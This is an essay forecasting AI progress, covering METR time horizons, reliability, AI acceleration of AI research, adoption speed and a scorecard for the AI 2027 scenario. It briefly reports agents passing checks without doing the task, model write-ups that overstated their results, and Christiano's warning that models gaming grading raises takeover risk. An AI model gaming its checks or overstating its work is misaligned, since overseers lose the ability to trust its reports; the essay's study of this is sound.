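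People who extrapolated the older, slower trend were too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. A model reached about 12 hours within weeks. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

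The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A consistent error in those human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but at four months per doubling, that would move a forecast date by only about five months.

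Some doublings of AI time horizons are harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons came from progress through that easier range.

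Many forecasts depend on this one measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the measure the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. If several forecasters extend the same curve and get similar dates, their agreement adds little evidence beyond a single forecast.

### From 50% success to 99%

Few employers would accept a worker who failed at half of all tasks. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate what higher reliability requires. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of a task. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

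chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, this gives:

| Success rate | Longest task at that rate | Doublings of the horizon needed to reach that rate at ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 2.7 |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 9.4 |

An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks can therefore do only nine-minute tasks with 99% reliability. Its horizon would have to double about six times before it could do ten-hour tasks that reliably, which would take two years at four months per doubling. Each further nine of reliability would take another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. This agrees with Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work.

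METR's measurements suggest a wider gap. The model predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for the best public models in early 2026 it was an eighth. METR's curve relates task length to the odds of success, which are even at 50% and four to one at 80%. Since 4^1.5 is 8, an eightfold drop implies that the 50% horizon is divided by the odds raised to the power 1.5. At 99%, the odds are 99 to one, and 99^1.5 is about 985. The 12-hour agent's 99% horizon would then be 44 seconds, and raising it to 12 hours would take almost ten doublings instead of six, or more than three years.

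Nobody has tested this directly. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### When an agent can check its own work

The constant-failure model assumes that one mistake ruins the task. If the agent can find and fix 90% of its mistakes, its failure rate falls tenfold, and the task length in the table rises from nine minutes to almost an hour and a half. With a perfect checker, such as a proof checker in mathematics, the agent could keep trying until it succeeded.

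Retrying works only if the agent can detect its mistake and undo it. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but can't take back a payment or an email. Retrying also helps only when failures are partly due to chance. METR found that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, it would have completed only about two-thirds of them.

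An agent may also learn to pass the check without doing the task. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

AI models are still inconsistent, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Random slips could cause a drop of that size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get five independent tries all right 86% of the time. But 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text, so an agent that misreads an image can't reliably catch the error by looking again.

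Christiano's argument therefore applies well to programming and mathematics, where checking the work doesn't depend on the ability that failed, while Karpathy's applies better to work that involves seeing, dealing with strangers or taking irreversible steps.

### Agents inside AI companies

AI research matters more than other office work because agents that speed it up also speed up the development of better agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents, working unaided in October, completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

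These results put the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work at about two and a half hours, far below the values METR measured on its test tasks months earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap between 80% horizons. He estimates from other benchmark scores that September's best model would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

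Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as described. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam answers this objection and others in an addendum, but his figure of 26.7 hours is an extrapolation beyond the range METR trusts. He is still right that real tasks are messier than test tasks, and METR also found that agents did worse on messy ones.

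It's harder to tell how fast the agents are improving at real work. The rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is slightly less than one doubling of the horizon under the constant-failure model, but more than two doublings under METR's flatter curve. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

In September OpenAI reported that a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours (eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). Fortune (2026) reported that people also still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

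Other tests show similar limits. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models given real tasks from Epoch AI met the organisation's standard for employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks within a year.

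### Inventing a method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether agents could make a discovery by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task and both had already been exposed to the human method.

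This is a single task, so it can't show how often agents would make a discovery. It is informative because the models could measure every result, and this fast feedback, which helped AI in mathematics, wasn't enough for them to produce a good new idea.

Feedback helps much more when the goal is to improve something that already exists. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people tried to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as those using an older model, Opus 4.6, got in eight. People can time a program and know immediately whether it runs faster. Checking whether an idea is worth a month of computing time takes much longer, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

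Much of the engineering in AI research therefore gets fast feedback, as work in mathematics does, but the field's largest decisions do not. That should make the engineering easier to automate than the choice of what to study.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Research can speed up a great deal even if AI never invents anything. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

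METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

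Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers must be working if progress has doubled. Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power grew no faster than before, the methods must have improved about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

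speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling or tripling the speed without more computing power requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times as much, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

A tenfold speedup requires AI to save at least 90% of researchers' time. Suppose researchers spend 60% of their time on tasks that AI makes ten times faster. The remaining 40% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 46% of the original time and the researchers work 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, they would work only 2.5 times as fast. Agents that complete fewer than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks unaided seem unlikely to save 90% of researchers' time. However, Anthropic's internal models may be better,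 and agents can save time even when they need help.

Cotra calculates by naive extrapolation that AI would reach superintelligence within a year if the acceleration kept compounding. That would require AI to take over the remaining tasks too, including choosing research directions. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

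### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even if AI became able to do most office work in 2030, its economic effects would still take decades. They separate the invention of methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products, and the slower changes organisations make to benefit from them. Progress on benchmarks mainly measures the first of these.

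Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they put a motor on each machine and rearranged the building around the flow of work, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Electricity changed almost everything, so calling AI a "normal" technology doesn't imply that it is unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the pace even if AI eventually changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

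Critics reply that AI can speed up its own adoption. Patel has argued that an AI as capable as a person would be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, because it could read all the company's documents in minutes and a manager could copy it. It could also write the software that connects it to old systems, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that needed to change to use them. AI companies can avoid most of the usual obstacles when they use AI in their own research, because they don't need customers' trust and need permission from few regulators.

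The number of users supports the critics. In September 2026, less than four years after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). But the figure is weak evidence of how much work has changed, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user.

Employment figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor so far. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction jobs were 319,000 above trend.

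Layoffs are an imperfect measure because companies can blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Companies can also reduce staff by not hiring, and hiring has stalled. Low figures today also don't rule out rapid change later. Waymo had no public driverless service in early 2020 and was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week five years later.

Radiology suggests that employment can stay high long after software becomes good at part of a job. But if AI could do every task in the job, employers would no longer need people for the rest of it. The main obstacles to replacing workers would then be regulation and habit, which vary a lot between jobs. A software company can switch to AI agents next month, while a hospital may need a change in the law.

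### How AI 2027 has scored

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The scenario describes events almost month by month, so readers can check its predictions before then.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 85% by August 2025 | About 75% then, and 80.9% at the end of the year | Late |
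| 80% time horizon | About 4 hours at the end of 2025 | About 1.5 hours for public models in early 2026 | Late |
| AI's effect on AI research | Methods improve three times as fast in January 2027 | Roughly two to three times as fast at Anthropic by October 2026 | On time or early, if METR is right |

The first two forecasts come from comments on tdo's post. Companies' internal models had reached 3 to 4 hours by early 2026, so the second forecast was nearly right for those models but not for released ones.

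The authors graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

METR's findings at Anthropic then made the scenario look less aggressive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the speedup is several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.) Naam disagrees, because the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for real work.

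So far, AI has reached benchmark scores months later than *AI 2027* predicted, a much smaller error than in most self-driving forecasts. But the most important events in the scenario are still to come, and they depend on AI doing the parts of research it is currently worst at.

### Where forecasters stand in late 2026

| Forecaster | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | High risk of an AI takeover within three years | Training rewards high scores, and models are learning to game the grading |
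| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI's rapid progress in mathematics |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About ten years until agents work like employees | Missing abilities and the march of nines |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Median of 2040 for full automation, with a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and machines still lack many human abilities |

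Christiano's statement, which Forbes Australia reported from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, is about danger rather than economic change. But AI would have to be extremely capable to take over, so he must think there is a substantial chance of such AI by 2029. In 2023 he gave only a 30% chance that AI would be as economically useful as cheap simulations of human experts by July 2033.

Unlike the self-driving engineers who had doubted his bets, the AI researchers he most respected thought his forecast was too low. This is a limited reason not to apply the failure of self-driving forecasts directly to AI, because he chose which researchers to respect, and people who expect AI to succeed soon are more likely to work on it.

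In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel explains why he changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His forecast for AI researchers is reasonable, since their work shares some of the features that helped AI in mathematics. Extending it to every field by 2030 is much riskier, because a proof checker can't verify whether a model has treated a patient or run a company well.

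Erdil, an AI researcher who has long been sceptical of rapid takeoff, gave these estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published. His main argument against an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, is that automated researchers would have to wait for experiments, just as human ones do. In Cotra's formula, a hundredfold increase in labour with the same computing power speeds up discovery only tenfold. The gain would be even smaller if labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes.

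Erdil's and Patel's forecast dates differ more than their views do, because Patel forecasts what AI will be able to do, while Erdil's median date is for automating everything, including physical work.

### A forecast in three stages

A forecaster can show these disagreements by estimating capability, reliability and deployment separately. For example, the forecaster could estimate all three for a future in which AI does half of the work that Americans did entirely at a computer in 2026, without anyone checking each result. This is narrower than transformative AI. Karpathy guesses that work done entirely at a computer makes up 10% to 20% of the economy.

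Suppose the capability agents need is a 50% horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. The rough figure for OpenAI's research tasks is two and a half hours, so the horizon would have to double six times. At four months per doubling, that would take two years.

For reliability, suppose employers want 99% success on those month-long tasks. The constant-failure model requires six more doublings, or another two years.

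Radiology is a reasonable starting point for estimating how long deployment will take. About 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely eight years after software first beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia. An estimate of ten years for AI to reach half of all computer work implies slightly faster adoption than that. The three stages add up to 14 years, so the forecast date is the end of 2040.

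Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Changed assumption | Length of that stage | New date |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | End of 2040 |
| Capability: real work turns out like mathematics, so agents start from a 20-hour horizon | 1 year | End of 2039 |
| Capability: horizons double every seven months | 3.5 years | Mid-2042 |
| Reliability: agents can check most of their own work | 6 months | Mid-2039 |
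| Reliability: METR's flatter curve is right, so 99% takes ten doublings | 3.3 years | Early 2042 |
| Deployment: companies adopt agents as quickly as people adopted chatbots | 3 years | End of 2033 |
| Deployment: organisations take as long as factories did with electricity | 40 years | End of 2070 |

The forecast date for transformative AI shifts by 37 years depending on whether chatbots or electricity is used as the precedent, but by less than three years depending on whether Karpathy or Christiano is right. Under all the fast assumptions, the date is mid-2031.

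Someone forecasting only when AI will be *able* to do the work would stop after the first two stages, at the end of 2030. If faster AI research halves the doubling time again, that date moves to the end of 2028, but the final date moves only to the end of 2038 unless adoption also speeds up.

Adding the stages together makes the forecast somewhat too late, because the stages overlap. Waymo opened its service before its cars could handle everything, and companies already use agents for tasks where a person can correct the mistakes. But physical work would make the date for transformative AI later, because robots still need training data that nobody has collected and factories have to build each robot.

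None of these dates has a probability yet. Suppose a forecaster keeps the first two stages fixed and gives the chatbot, radiology and electricity patterns chances of 30%, 50% and 20%. This gives a 30% chance that AI does half of this work by the end of 2035 and an 80% chance by the end of 2045. The first evidence would come by the end of 2030. If agents still can't complete month-long tasks reliably by then, the forecaster was too optimistic about capability or reliability, however quickly companies are adopting them.
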